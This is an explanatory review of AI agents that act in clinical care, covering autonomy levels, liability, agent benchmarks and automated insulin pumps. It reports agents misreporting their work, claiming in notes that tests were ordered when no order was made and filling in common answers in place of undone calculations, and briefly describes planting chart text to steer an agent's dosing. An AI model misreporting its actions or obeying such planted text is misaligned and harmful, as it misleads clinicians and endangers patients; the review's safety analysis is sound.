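# AI agents in clinical care: safety, assurance and liability when software controls treatment

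## From advice to control of treatment

A clinical agent is AI software that pursues a clinical task over several steps and acts through tools such as the electronic health record. Hospitals have long used software that only advises, such as by warning of a drug interaction or scoring a patient's risk, and leaves a doctor to decide and act. In a short review of the field, Ardic (2026) says an agent can also plan towards a goal, use tools, and adapt its next action to the result of the last one. Ardic treats human oversight as a safeguard people add to an agent, not as one of its capabilities, so the word "agent" doesn't specify how much the software may do alone.

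The people who build and use these products disagree about what "agentic" means. Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues (2026), in *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now*, interviewed 20 developers, clinicians and researchers in the United States between August and December 2025. Some used the word for software that breaks a task into parts and schedules them itself. Others used it for a workflow with fixed steps, and one participant would not call most current systems agentic, because most do only one task well. Questions about safety and blame depend on a narrower property, treatment control, which is the software's power to start, change, continue or stop a treatment without a clinician approving that particular action.

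### One dose change, step by step

In heart failure the heart pumps too weakly, and fluid collects in the legs and lungs. A diuretic makes the kidneys remove more of this fluid. Too low a dose leaves the patient breathless and may put her in hospital, while too high a dose dehydrates her, injures her kidneys and lowers her potassium, which can disturb her heart rhythm.

In a hypothetical case, an agent reads a patient's daily weight and symptoms, orders potassium and kidney tests, and changes her diuretic dose. She is 74 and, according to her medication list, takes 40 mg of the diuretic furosemide each morning. On Monday her scale shows 2 kg more than on Friday, and she reports getting out of breath on the stairs.

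| Step | What can go wrong | Who can still catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Read the record | Her cardiologist raised the dose to 80 mg last week, in a letter that nobody copied into the medication list | A clinician who opens the letter; the pharmacist who dispensed the higher dose; the patient |
| Find what is missing | She has started taking ibuprofen for her knee, which makes the body hold fluid and strains the kidneys, and the agent does not ask | Someone who talks to her |
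| Order a test | The agent requests the blood test for next week instead of tomorrow | A nurse or clinician who sees the request |
| Interpret it | Blood cells burst in the tube, so a low potassium level looks normal | The laboratory, which flags damaged samples; a clinician who reads the flag |
| Choose an action | The agent picks a higher dose when stopping the ibuprofen would have been enough | A clinician who sees the proposal before it becomes an order |
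| Issue the order | The order gives the new dose twice a day instead of once | The clinician who signs, if anyone does; dose-limit checks in the record software |
| Dispense or deliver | She misreads the instruction | The pharmacist, if she needs new tablets; otherwise she or her family |
| Observe the effect | Her weight falls, the agent counts that as success, and nobody measures her potassium | Whoever orders and reads the next blood test |

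A wrong dose becomes a hazard, a state of the system that can lead to patient harm, once it is an active order. Harm follows only if the patient takes the tablets, so a person who steps in before then prevents it, and after that a person can only limit it.

Some of these errors are harder to detect than others. With the stale medication list, the agent "doubles" her dose to the 80 mg she already takes, so everyone believes her treatment has been stepped up when nothing has changed. The ibuprofen error is worse, because the reviewer sees a tidy proposal and nothing on the screen shows that the agent failed to ask a question. One person interviewed by Aránguiz Dias and colleagues considered omissions as serious as fabrications, and gave a missing milligram amount as an example of immediate danger.

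The checks are also not independent of one another. If the agent that misread the list also writes the summary the cardiologist uses to approve the order, the approval rests on the same mistake. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues cite research on multi-agent medical systems in which agents that rarely fabricated information alone did so at rates approaching 14% when connected in a pipeline, because early errors led later components to make things up.

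The pharmacist may also no longer be involved. A new prescription goes through a pharmacy, but a patient can receive a message telling her to take two of the tablets she already has at home without a pharmacist seeing it. After the order goes out, the patient is the only person left who could object.

### Five levels of autonomy

Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, a viewpoint article in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, divide the range from advice to control into five levels. The diuretic agent could sit at any of them:

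- A0, informational support. The agent shows the cardiologist a chart of her weights, her last potassium result and her dose history.
- A1, advisory decision support. The agent adds a recommendation, such as 80 mg. A cardiologist who agrees still has to write the order.
- A2, human-confirmed execution. The agent prepares the order and the message to the patient, and both wait until the cardiologist approves them. This is case-by-case approval: a clinician must authorise each action before it takes effect.
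- A3, bounded delegated action. The cardiologist sets limits in advance, say a dose between 20 and 80 mg, one change a week at most, and a normal potassium result from the past three days. Inside the limits the agent changes the dose itself. Outside them it escalates, which means that it stops and hands the case to a clinician.
- A4, adaptive autonomous management. The agent runs the treatment over months and revises the plan as she changes. It might move her target weight, test more often as her kidneys weaken, or add a second drug.

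A level applies to a pairing of task and action within a particular workflow, not to a whole product. The diuretic agent could order blood tests at A3 and change doses at A2. *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology* proposes a similar split for kidney care, in which software may monitor laboratory values and spot missing tests automatically, while explicit thresholds determine which actions need a clinician's confirmation and which must be handed over to a clinician. A vendor's statement that its agent "is A3" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the task, action and workflow.

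Liu and Liu mark two boundaries on their scale. The first is between A1 and A2, where the software begins to prepare actions that a computer can execute. They require the authorisation at A2 to be explicit, informed and specific to the case. A cardiologist who clicks through forty approvals without reading them is not giving informed authorisation, so the software is no longer operating at A2 in practice. The second boundary is between A2 and A3, where individual cases are no longer authorised.

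That second boundary, between A2 and A3, matters most because at A3 the patient takes the new dose even if nobody reviews it, while at A2 nothing happens until someone does.

As an invented example, suppose the agent changes 200 doses a week across a clinic and gets 2% of them, or four, wrong. If the approving clinician catches a share *c* of the wrong orders, 4(1 − *c*) reach patients at A2, or two a week when *c* is one half. At A3 all four reach patients. If the clinic instead reviews each week's orders every Friday afternoon, and the errors fall evenly across the week, a wrong order will have stood for three and a half days on average before anyone examines it, even if the review catches every error.

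The value of A2 therefore depends on *c*. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other available information shows it is wrong, lowers *c* towards zero. If *c* is zero, patients at A2 are exposed to the same errors as patients at A3, and the only difference is that a clinician has signed off on them.

One argument for crossing the boundary is that waiting for approval can delay treatment. A proposal that the agent makes on Friday evening may wait until Monday, while the fluid keeps collecting. Liu and Liu do not treat the higher levels as a goal, and they hold that A1 or A2 may remain the right level for some actions. They would make any grant of authority depend on an "autonomy safety case". A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. A clinic can gather some of that evidence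 in shadow mode, where the agent runs on live cases and the clinic records its decisions without carrying them out. The scale is still a proposal, and Liu and Liu call for independent tests of whether different people would assign the same action to the same level.

Works written for other purposes make the same distinction. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* treats drafting a set of orders for approval and placing an order autonomously as different levels of agency. According to *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* (2026), academic medical centres wrote most of their governance rules for advisory AI. These rules cover how to validate and display a model's output, but not software that acts. The physicians and nurses in *Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work* described a shift from consulting a tool to delegating part of a workflow, though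 the interviewers had not suggested that distinction.

Labels for levels of autonomy differ between sources. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* uses L0 to L5 and puts the move to delegated execution at Level 3. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) also uses A0 to A4, but its A4 means an agent that may hand part of its authority to subordinate agents, which is unrelated to adapting a treatment plan. American billing codes classify AI services as assistive, augmentative or autonomous according to how much of the clinical work the algorithm performs, as National Law Review's *American Medical Association's New AI Billing Codes Draw Nursing Opposition* explains. A program that interprets heart tracings without a physician could therefore count as "autonomous" even if it has no power to change anyone's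 treatment. Readers who see one of these labels in a contract or press release need to know which scale it comes from to interpret it.

### The parties

Six parties are involved with the diuretic agent. The model developer is the AI laboratory that trained the general model underlying the agent. The product company built the agent on that model, wrote its instructions, connected its tools and sells it. The provider is the hospital, clinic or practice that uses the agent to treat patients, and the provider's staff decide which patients it covers and who receives its escalations. The clinician sets the agent's limits or approves its orders. The insurer here is the liability insurer, which pays when one of the other parties owes compensation, rather than the health insurer, which pays for treatment. The patient provides weight readings, takes the tablets and suffers any injury.

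Becker's Hospital Review's *AI liability* divides responsibility among only three parties. Developers answer for design and performance claims, health systems for local validation and training, and clinicians for appropriate use. For an agent, it helps to split "developer" into the model developer and the product company. The model developer can change the model without any experience of heart-failure patients, and the product company may know a lot about heart failure but very little about what changed in the model.

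The American Medical Association released a non-binding framework for clinical agents on 13 October 2026. According to Kallur's summary in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, accountability should follow each participant's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. These criteria are sensible, but in the example they assign accountability to different parties. The cardiologist has the authority but may not know about last night's software update, and the product company that controls the update cannot see that this patient takes ibuprofen.

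### Why stopping is not a safe state

Most machines have a safe state, which is usually "off". A faulty lift, for example, stops and only delays its passengers. But when an agent that controls treatment stops, the patient remains on Friday's dose even if their fluid balance has changed by Monday. Treatment therefore needs a fallback, meaning the treatment and staffing that take over when someone stops the agent or it fails. The fallback must provide clinical continuity, meaning that the patient's treatment continues without a harmful gap. Escalation can also leave a gap. If the agent hands over a case at 2 a.m. to an inbox that nobody opens until 9 a.m., the case goes seven hours without a decision.

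Even a scheduling decision can injure a patient through delay. Medical Device Network gives the case of a patient with a swollen leg whose test an agent books in the ordinary way. The system has worked operationally, but the swelling comes from a clot, which travels to the lungs before the test takes place, and the patient ends up in intensive care. The harm came from the date of the appointment, which most people would consider an administrative matter.

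Effects also take time to appear, and the benefits may show before the harms. If the agent raises the dose on Monday, the patient may weigh a kilogram less by Wednesday, but her potassium can keep falling for days after that, and only a blood test will show it. An agent that judged its decision by her weight would record a success while the risk from low potassium was still increasing.

*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) treats reversibility as a property of the action, regardless of who authorised it. The clinic can easily cancel a blood test, and it can cancel a dose change until the patient swallows the tablet. It cannot undo a dangerous heart rhythm, even if a cardiologist signed the order. One person interviewed by Aránguiz Dias and colleagues said that a moderate error rate might be tolerable in outpatient primary care, where follow-up allows correction, but unacceptable in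 an emergency room. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* recommends putting human review before the high-consequence or irreversible action, not at the end as a formality. For the diuretic agent, that would mean letting most test orders go through and focusing the cardiologist's attention on the dose.

### Levels in use in late 2026

Most clinical AI still works at the bottom of the scale. The American Medical Association's *AI Usage Among Doctors Doubles as Confidence in Technology Grows* (2026) found that 81% of the physicians surveyed use AI in their practices, most commonly to summarise research and write clinical notes. There are also systems at A2. An interviewee of Aránguiz Dias and colleagues described an assistant for programming brain stimulators that cuts the clinician's time from fifteen minutes to five, with a clinician reviewing the settings before they take effect. The same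 study concluded that fully autonomous systems do not exist in clinical settings, which matched what its participants had seen in 2025 but is too strong as a general statement. Closed-loop controllers, which measure a patient's state and adjust treatment automatically, have set insulin doses for years. According to a doctor's opinion column in the Hindustan Times, *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*, the US regulator cleared UpDoc in 2025 to give adults with type 2 diabetes insulin-dose instructions within limits that clinicians set, which fits the description of A3. In Utah, a pilot app that prescribes acne creams and gels has permission to move from A2 to A3. A physician checks the first 100 patients' prescriptions before release and later ones only afterwards, as HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reports. ADVOCATE,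 a US government research programme, aims to develop agents that adjust heart drugs. UpDoc and the Utah app fall short of A4 because both work within a range of treatment that people fixed beforehand.

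## How well agents read records and order tests

Before an agent changes a diuretic dose, it has to find out what dose the patient takes now, how her kidneys are working and what happened at her last visit. It gets nearly all of this from the electronic health record, so misreading the record can make every later step wrong.

### What the agent sees

Agents usually access records through Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR), a standard that the major vendors of record software support. FHIR divides a chart into linked entries, each with a type. A blood result or a weight is an Observation, a diagnosis is a Condition, a prescription is a MedicationRequest, and a letter is a DocumentReference.

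For *PhysicianBench*, Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues (2026) built a test record system on this standard. The agent receives a written task and 14 tools. Some tools search the chart, and the server returns the matching entries as structured text. Others create a new entry, such as a prescription, a test order, a referral or a message to the patient. At each turn the model may write out its reasoning before it names a tool and fills in the details. Ordinary software carries out the call and adds the result to a running history, which the model reads before its next turn. The loop ends when the model gives a final answer or reaches the limit of 100 turns.

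The agent reads only the parts of the chart that its searches return. For the 74-year-old with heart failure, a search for prescriptions returns furosemide 40 mg. The letter that raised the dose to 80 mg is a different type of entry, so the agent may never open it. To order a potassium test, the agent creates a ServiceRequest. At level A2 the request waits as a draft, and at A3 it goes straight to the laboratory.

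Even the right entries are easy to misread. Cuturrufo, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *PatientFlowSynth*, point out that a MedicationRequest shows that someone ordered a drug, not that the patient received it. A result with the status "entered in error" is not a negative result. FHIR gives a completed visit the status "finished", so an agent that searches for visits marked "completed" finds none and may conclude that there weren't any.

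### MIRA: a simulated emergency department

The best-known test of an agent that does all of this itself appeared in *Nature* in June 2026. MIRA (Medical Intelligence for Reasoning and Action) comes from TUD Dresden, Heidelberg University and other institutions, and works inside a sealed, virtual health record. According to The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies*, it can choose from more than 85,000 options across eleven tools. It takes a history, orders laboratory work, microbiology and imaging, interprets the results, lists possible diagnoses and writes a treatment plan, which may include prescriptions, surgery or admission. MIRA has to come up with each test itself and find it among thousands of options, rather than pick from the handful of answers in an exam question.

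The researchers tested MIRA on more than 500 real emergency cases from MIMIC-IV, a public database of hospital records. A second AI agent played the patient, and Nature Asia, the publisher's press service, says this agent's answers matched the histories in the clinical notes. The Decoder's headline describes MIRA as rivalling doctors. TU Dresden (2026) presents it more modestly, as a co-pilot for routine tasks within a scope the team defined precisely beforehand. Alfonso Valencia of the Barcelona Supercomputing Centre, commenting in Science Media Centre Spain's *Two AI models demonstrate their potential for patient management* (2026), called MIRA a significant technical advance but a research development, not a system that hospitals use.

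Simulations built from past notes have limits that adding more cases does not remove. The simulated patient can only repeat what somebody wrote down. If the triage nurse never asked about ibuprofen, the simulated patient cannot mention it, so an agent gets no credit for asking a better question than the original staff did. The interview is also easier than a real one, because a clinician has already sorted the patient's account into symptoms and dates.

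Tests raise a similar problem, because a past record holds results only for the tests that clinicians ordered at the time. When an agent orders a different one, the simulator must either reject the order or make up a result, and both steer the agent towards what the original doctors did. The simulated patient also never gets better or worse, so graders can compare a prescription with the notes or a doctor's opinion, but they can't see its effect on the patient, such as a drop in potassium.

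One of MIRA's developers seems to share part of this concern. Ruhrberg Estévez and Kather (2026) argue in *How to benchmark medical AI agents* that tests should cover clinical reasoning, the safety of the process and resource use as well as the final output.

### PhysicianBench and HealthAgentBench

PhysicianBench is closer to the diuretic case because its agents must write orders into a chart. Its 100 tasks come from real electronic consultations, in which a primary care doctor sends a specialist a question and the specialist reads the chart and replies. The charts come from de-identified Stanford records, and a panel of 11 physicians reviewed the tasks. A typical task takes about 27 tool calls.

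In one sample task, a patient with adrenal insufficiency reports worsening fatigue and unstable blood pressure, and asks whether her hydrocortisone dose is adequate. The agent must find the dose and recent laboratory results, recognise that 15 mg a day is at the low end, propose new morning and evening doses, create a cardiology referral, and write a plan for what to do if she doesn't improve. In the replay that Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues put on their project page, Claude Opus 4.6 passed two of the six checkpoints. The benchmark has 670 checkpoints, and an agent completes a task successfully only if it passes every checkpoint in that task. Code checks whether an order exists in the record system, and a language model grades the agent's reasoning and notes against a rubric.

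Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues tested 12 models. GPT-5.5 came first, completing 46.3% of tasks on a single attempt and 28% on all three attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 followed at 31.7%, and the best open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, reached 18.7%. The leaderboard still listed the same 12 models in June 2026, so these scores are not direct evidence about later models such as Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra.

Those later models appear in the revised version of *HealthAgentBench*, a Microsoft Research benchmark (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Six agents had one attempt at each of its 75 tasks. Opus 5.5 passed 57.3% (43 tasks), GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 50.7% each, and Opus 5 passed 32% (24 tasks). Because Opus 5.5 did so much better than Opus 5, the PhysicianBench scores probably understate what agents could do by late 2026. With only 75 tasks, the 95% interval around the top score runs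 from about 46% to 68%, so the order of the top three is uncertain. Scores from the earlier edition aren't comparable because it had only 54 tasks (*PatientAgentBench*, 2026).

HealthAgentBench tests agents on correcting X-ray reports, reading CT and MRI scans, selecting tumour tissue on slides, building models that predict events or survival, and analysing records. None of its nine categories involves ordering a test or treating anyone. Performance varied widely between categories. The best agents passed nine of ten tasks on selecting tumour areas but only three of ten on CT.

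Two of the categories test record reading. In one, the agent answers specific clinical questions by querying a database and calculating, and Opus 5.5 passed all six tasks. In the other, the agent must find errors that the researchers planted across eight tables with more than 800,000 rows, including impossible measurements and conflicting demographic details. Opus 5.5 also scored highest in this category, passing four of eight tasks. The best agent therefore answers reliably when told what to look for, but misses some problems it has to find by itself. A stale medication list is the second kind of problem, because nobody tells the diuretic agent that a letter contradicts the list.

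### Why the scores differ so much

Agents look far better on an older test, *MedAgentBench* (2025), which has 300 tasks in a simulated FHIR record system with 100 patient profiles. Most of the tasks are single steps, such as finding a laboratory value or placing one order. Stanford HAI's *Stanford Develops Real-World Benchmarks for Healthcare AI Agents* put the best model at 69.67% in early results. By mid-2026, *Cura 1T* (2026) reported 94.0% for its developers' own specialised medical model and 93.7% for the strongest general model in the comparison.

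| Test | The agent's work | A pass requires | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MedAgentBench* | Mostly one lookup or one order | The single task done correctly | About 94% (developer's figure) |
| *PhysicianBench* | A whole consultation, with orders and a note | Every checkpoint | 46.3% |
| *HealthAgentBench* | Analysis of scans, slides and records, without orders | A set threshold, often complete correctness | 57.3% |

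Kimi K2.6 scored 84.7% on MedAgentBench, according to *Cura 1T*, but 17% on PhysicianBench. The greater length of PhysicianBench tasks could by itself produce a gap of that size. If each step succeeded 84.7% of the time and the steps were independent, an agent would have about a 17% chance of completing ten or eleven of them. The tasks also differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove that length caused the gap, but a score of 94% on single orders doesn't mean that an agent can manage 94% of patients.

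The software around a model also affects its results. In *MedHarnessBench*, Tang and Wang (2026) ran eight agents on 342 tasks, including all of PhysicianBench, with and without an added layer that gathers evidence, tracks the state of the work, verifies actions and controls permissions. With the same model, tools and instructions, and three attempts allowed per task, adding the layer raised the success rate in 19 of 24 combinations of agent and test environment. A provider buying an agent should therefore ask for results on the whole product, since results for the model may not carry over. The test set-up can also matter. A Cura 1T checkpoint reached 97.3% on MedAgentBench after a series of changes, the last of which corrected a bug in the evaluation.

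Results also vary with whether the model is given the evidence or has to find it. *Synthetic Hospital* (2026) isolates this effect by running a model in three ways: with the full context in a single turn, with the same context inside an agent loop, and with 13 tools it must use to gather the evidence itself. None of the ten models tested came near the maximum score on any task.

Even a test in which the agent runs its own searches may be tidier than real hospital work. *SimEHR*, from the Stanford group HealthRex, criticises tests that deliver neatly formatted data, because they skip finding the right tab, reading a scanned report, noticing a result that nobody flagged, and signing an order instead of leaving it as a draft. SimEHR makes the agent work from screenshots with a mouse and keyboard. So far it is a preview with a demonstration task, and its developers plan to build a version of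 PhysicianBench inside it.

### What goes wrong

Averaged across the 12 models in PhysicianBench, about half of the failed checkpoints involved clinical reasoning, while 19% involved action, 18% documentation and 12% retrieval. Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues examined GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 more closely and found that outright wrong conclusions were rare. The agents mostly reached a broadly correct conclusion but left out a detail, such as a dose, a safety warning or a monitoring plan. For a diuretic, the missing detail could be the potassium test.

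The most common failure when agents place orders is that the agent writes the correct order in its note but never creates it in the record system. A clinician who reads "potassium test ordered for tomorrow" has no reason to check, and nobody draws the blood. This error depends little on the model's medical ability, and a simple remedy is to have software search for the order after the agent reports placing it.

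Agents also state things that the chart contradicts. Opus 4.6 said a patient was not taking a stomach-acid drug when the record listed pantoprazole, which treats stomach acid. GPT-5.5 tended to report the literal data, and it made many more tool calls, about 42 per task compared with 25 for Opus 4.6. In HealthAgentBench, Opus 5 was given 51 questions at once, left 24 calculations undone and filled in the most frequent answers from its training examples. Opus 5.5 split the same work among subagents and got all 51 right, so newer models may no longer fail this way. The failure is still alarming because a common value looks plausible even when it is a guess.

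Copying a mistake can make it look confirmed. Suppose the agent reads the stale medication list and writes "furosemide 40 mg daily" in its note. The next week it finds that the list and the note agree, but only because the note was copied from the list. Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues found that errors from earlier steps caused most of the documentation failures in the two models they examined closely. In a live record, those errors would remain after the task ended, and other agents and clinicians would read them.

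Confusing one patient with another should be rarer, but it does more harm. One of the scores in Tang and Wang combines the share of the required evidence that the agent found with a separate mark for tying it to the right patient, so an agent that mixes up patients loses only part of the credit. Partial credit makes sense for diagnosing software faults, but it would be absurd in treatment, where a mix-up would mean dosing a woman on somebody else's blood test. A separate score for conduct does fall to zero after a critical violation. Unit errors are similar. Simple software can reject a weight of 700 kg because it looks impossible, but if the agent reads 150 pounds as 150 kg, the weight falls within the human range and passes.

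Excessive ordering is harder to spot because each test looks prudent on its own. Laboratories commonly set the normal range to include 95% of healthy people, so each test flags about one healthy person in twenty. If ten such tests were independent, 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, of healthy people would have at least one abnormal result. Someone then has to act on that result, which can cause harm. For example, a scan that the agent orders for breathlessness may show a harmless spot on the lung that leads to a biopsy, which can cause bleeding. A grader that only checks for the expected order will miss five unnecessary ones beside it, so Ruhrberg Estévez and Kather's call to measure resource use matters for safety as well as cost.

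A potassium test on Monday helps only if the agent or a person reads the value on Tuesday and acts on it. PhysicianBench can grade a written plan for follow-up, but the run stops at the agent's final answer and the researchers then discard the record system. The benchmark therefore can't show whether an agent would notice on Tuesday that no result had arrived. An agent that runs only when a new result comes in will never react to a sample that the laboratory lost, so it also needs a timer.

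Someone could also deliberately plant text in a chart to steer the agent towards a drug or away from a warning. Patient messages, uploaded letters and outside referrals all enter the chart, and a language model reads them in the same stream as its own instructions. Developers can instruct the model to treat chart text as data, but it may not always comply. Ordinary software outside the model can limit doses and which charts the agent may write to, and these limits hold regardless of what the model has read.

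### How errors add up

If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and errors are independent, it has a 90.4% chance (0.99¹⁰) of completing a ten-step run without an error. At 27 steps, the average number of tool calls in a PhysicianBench task, that chance falls to 76%. For 99% of ten-step runs to be error-free, the agent would have to get each step right 99.9% of the time.

Checks can make up for an agent's unreliability. If a check after each step catches and corrects 90% of errors, the error rate falls from 1% to 0.1% a step, and 99% of ten-step runs have no errors. A second, independent check of the same quality raises this to 99.9%. But if 60% of the errors come from a source that the check also relies on, such as an outdated medication list, the check cannot catch those errors, however well it catches the rest.

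| Arrangement (invented figures) | Errors left per step | Flawless ten-step runs |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 1% | 90.4% |
| One check that catches 90% of errors | 0.1% | 99.0% |
| Two such checks, independent | 0.01% | 99.9% |
| One check, blind to 60% of errors | 0.64% | 93.8% |
| Two checks, both blind to the same 60% | 0.604% | 94.1% |

The second check in the last row adds almost nothing. Calling the patient or checking what the pharmacy dispensed would add more than having another model read the same chart or a clinician read the agent's summary of it.

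Errors can also cluster within a run, which raises the share of flawless runs for the same average error rate. Suppose an agent misreads the patient at the start of 1% of runs and gets all ten steps wrong, but makes no errors in the other 99%. The average error rate per step is still 1%, yet 99% of runs are flawless. The bad runs are much worse, though, and harder to spot because the dose, the note and the message to the patient all agree.

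PhysicianBench offers some evidence that an agent's failures cluster on the same tasks across repeated attempts. If GPT-5.5 had the same 46.3% chance of success on every task and every attempt, it would succeed three times out of three on about 10% of tasks and at least once on about 85%. The measured figures were 28% and 57.4%. It succeeds nearly every time on some tasks, and it failed all three attempts on around 43%. Running the agent three times and taking a vote would therefore catch fewer mistakes than if its failures were independent, since it tends to fail again on hard tasks.

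### Confidence and abstention

An agent that could detect when it was likely to be wrong could stop and escalate. Song, Jeong and Sung (2025), in *Trustworthy Agents for Electronic Health Records through Confidence Estimation*, built an early example called TrustEHRAgent, which answers questions about hospital databases. The agent rates its confidence from 0 to 10 at each step of its reasoning. A language model then reads the question, the reasoning with its ratings, and the proposed answer, and assigns a probability to each of five levels of trust. The confidence score *C* is the probability-weighted average of those levels, scaled to between 0 and 1. The agent answers if *C* is at or above a threshold τ and abstains otherwise.

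Raising τ should cut the number of wrong answers, but it also cuts the number of right ones. To measure the trade-off, Song and colleagues set a minimum reliability *k*, so that at most (100 − *k*)% of the answers given may be wrong. Their score, HCAcc@*k*%, is the largest share of all questions that the agent can answer correctly within that limit:

HCAcc@*k*% = max over τ of (correct answers given ÷ all questions), subject to (wrong answers given ÷ answers given) ≤ (100 − *k*)/100

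TrustEHRAgent correctly answered 62.1% of questions about the MIMIC-III database with no limit on errors, 44.2% when at least 70% of the answers it gave had to be right, and 3.3% when at least 90% did. On a second database, eICU, the scores were 59.8%, 25.3% and 2.2%. The two comparison agents with confidence estimates fell to zero at the 70% level. At the 90% level, TrustEHRAgent answered less than 4% of the MIMIC-III questions and declined the rest. These are 2025 results, and a stronger model would start from higher accuracy. The scores are also somewhat optimistic, because the formula uses the confidence threshold that gave the best result, while a clinic has to set one before it knows which answers are right.

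A confidence score also won't reveal that an agent has missed a record. The agent can be sure of its arithmetic on the medication list without suspecting that the letter exists. An agent can also be right to abstain by accident. In their main experiment, Cuturrufo and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Luna questions about synthetic charts and asked it to label each claim as supported, refuted, conflicting or lacking sufficient evidence. They then added one hint, that FHIR marks completed visits as "finished". Full success, which required correct labels, exact citations and complete searches, rose from 40.7% to 51.3%. But in the cases where the evidence was insufficient, the share of correct labels fell from 49.2% to 29.3%. A developer who counted only correct abstentions would have thought the hint made the agent worse. However, a failed search can produce the right label without the agent having examined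 the relevant records, and a working search exposes errors of interpretation.

Abstention also creates work for clinicians. At the 70% setting, TrustEHRAgent declined at least 37% of the MIMIC-III questions, and up to 30% of the answers it gave could be wrong. If the same rates held in a clinic with 200 dose decisions a week, at least 74 cases would go to a clinician, and up to 38 of the other 126 decisions could be wrong.

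## Devices and learned policies that already set doses

Insulin pumps have changed doses without a clinician's approval for years, partly because their task is much narrower than reading a patient's chart. People with type 1 diabetes make almost no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they have to take it. If they take too little, their glucose climbs and their blood can turn acidic (diabetic ketoacidosis). Taking too much makes glucose fall too low (hypoglycaemia), which can cause a seizure or unconsciousness when severe.

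### How an automated pump sets a dose

A sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes. Software predicts where the level is heading and calculates a dose, and a pump delivers it through a thin tube. In most systems the user still has to tell the pump about meals. A simplified version of the calculation is:

dose = (glucose − target) ÷ sensitivity − insulin still active

Sensitivity is how far one unit of insulin lowers this person's glucose. The last term counts insulin from earlier doses that has not acted yet. Without it, the pump would repeat a correction while the first one was still working.

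Suppose the sensor reads 210 mg/dL, the target is 110, one unit of insulin lowers glucose by 50, and half a unit is still active. The formula gives 100 ÷ 50 − 0.5 = 1.5 units. Together with the half unit already in the body, this lowers glucose by 100, to the target. But if the sensor reads 210 when the true level is 130, the correct dose is zero. The pump still gives 1.5 units, and the person's glucose falls to 30 mg/dL, which is low enough for them to lose consciousness.

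| Case (invented figures) | True glucose | Sensor reading | Dose | Glucose after the insulin has acted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor correct | 210 | 210 | 1.5 units | 110 |
| Sensor 80 too high | 130 | 210 | 1.5 units | 30 |
| Sensor 80 too high, pump gives only 60% of the correction | 130 | 210 | 0.9 units | 60 |
| Sensor 80 too low | 210 | 130 | None | 185 |

In the second row, the person ends up 80 below the target because the sensor read 80 too high. The sensitivity setting makes no difference, because the old and new insulin together always lower glucose by the reading minus the target. Feedback doesn't fix a constant sensor error, because the pump steers the false reading to 110 and leaves the true level at 30. It does help when the sensitivity setting is wrong, because later readings show glucose falling too fast and the pump can cut back.

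Manufacturers add several safeguards. A dose limit caps what the software may give at once or within an hour. In the third row, the cap leaves the person at 60 mg/dL, which is too low, but most people at that level can still notice and eat some sugar. The pump can also reduce or suspend insulin when it predicts low glucose, and sound an alarm. Neither safeguard would work here, because both depend on the sensor, which would still show 140 when the true level was 60. If readings stop arriving, the pump leaves automatic mode and returns to a preset basal rate, the slow background dose that the patient and clinician programmed earlier, but a wrong reading does not trigger this switch. Only the dose limit reduces the harm from a fault that nobody has noticed, and finding the fault takes a fingerprick blood test.

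### Trials of automated insulin delivery

Brown and colleagues published the pivotal trial of Control-IQ, the automation in Tandem's pumps, in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2019. The review *New closed-loop insulin systems* describes the trial as the longest randomised trial of a closed-loop system at that time. For six months, 168 people aged 14 or over used either Control-IQ or a pump and sensor without the automation. Time in the target glucose range rose from 61% to 71% of the day with Control-IQ, an extra 2.4 hours, and stayed at 59% in the control group. Control-IQ users also spent less time with low glucose. Since both groups had a pump and a sensor, the trial comes close to isolating the effect of the algorithm.

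Later trials also found that automated insulin delivery improved glucose control. *Daytime and nighttime glycemic control with control-IQ technology vs. standard therapy* pooled seven randomised trials and found that time with glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL rose by 11.75 percentage points (95% interval 9.54 to 13.97). The reduction in daytime low glucose was small and not statistically significant. *Closed-Loop Automated Insulin Delivery in Patients With Type 2 Diabetes* (Ali, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten trials with 786 adults and found that time in the normal range rose by about 22 percentage points.

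A newer trial, *Automated basal insulin delivery versus multiple daily injections in type 1 diabetes*, enrolled people aged 2 to 80 at 32 centres and compared two older Medtronic MiniMed systems with injections over six months. Among people who began with poor control, the automated systems lowered HbA1c, a measure of average glucose over about three months, by 0.7 percentage points more than injections did. Among those who began with better control, the systems cut time with glucose below 70 mg/dL by 4.8 percentage points, or about 69 minutes a day. The control group used injections rather than pumps, and not everyone in it had a continuous sensor, so these gains reflect the combined effect of the pump, sensor and algorithm.

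In *One Year Real-World Use of the Control-IQ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop Technology*, Breton and Kovatchev (2021) found that automation was active for a median of 94.2% of the time among 9,451 users. This figure is probably too high for users as a whole, because the analysis required more than a year of data and so excluded people who gave up early. Even in this group, the typical user spent about 84 minutes a day outside automatic mode, so the fallback has to work every day as part of ordinary treatment.

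Serious harm is rare, but the evidence on it is less settled than the evidence on glucose control. *Automated Insulin Delivery Systems and Glucose Management in Children and Adolescents* found eight cases of ketoacidosis among 519 young people in six trials, seven of them in the automated groups. Another review, *Efficacy of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes*, found no consistent increase and attributed the cases to failed infusion sets (the tube and needle that carry the insulin) or to patients not using the device as instructed. Eight cases are too few to show whether automated delivery raises the risk. An increase is plausible because pumps use only short-acting insulin, so a patient has little in reserve when a tube blocks.

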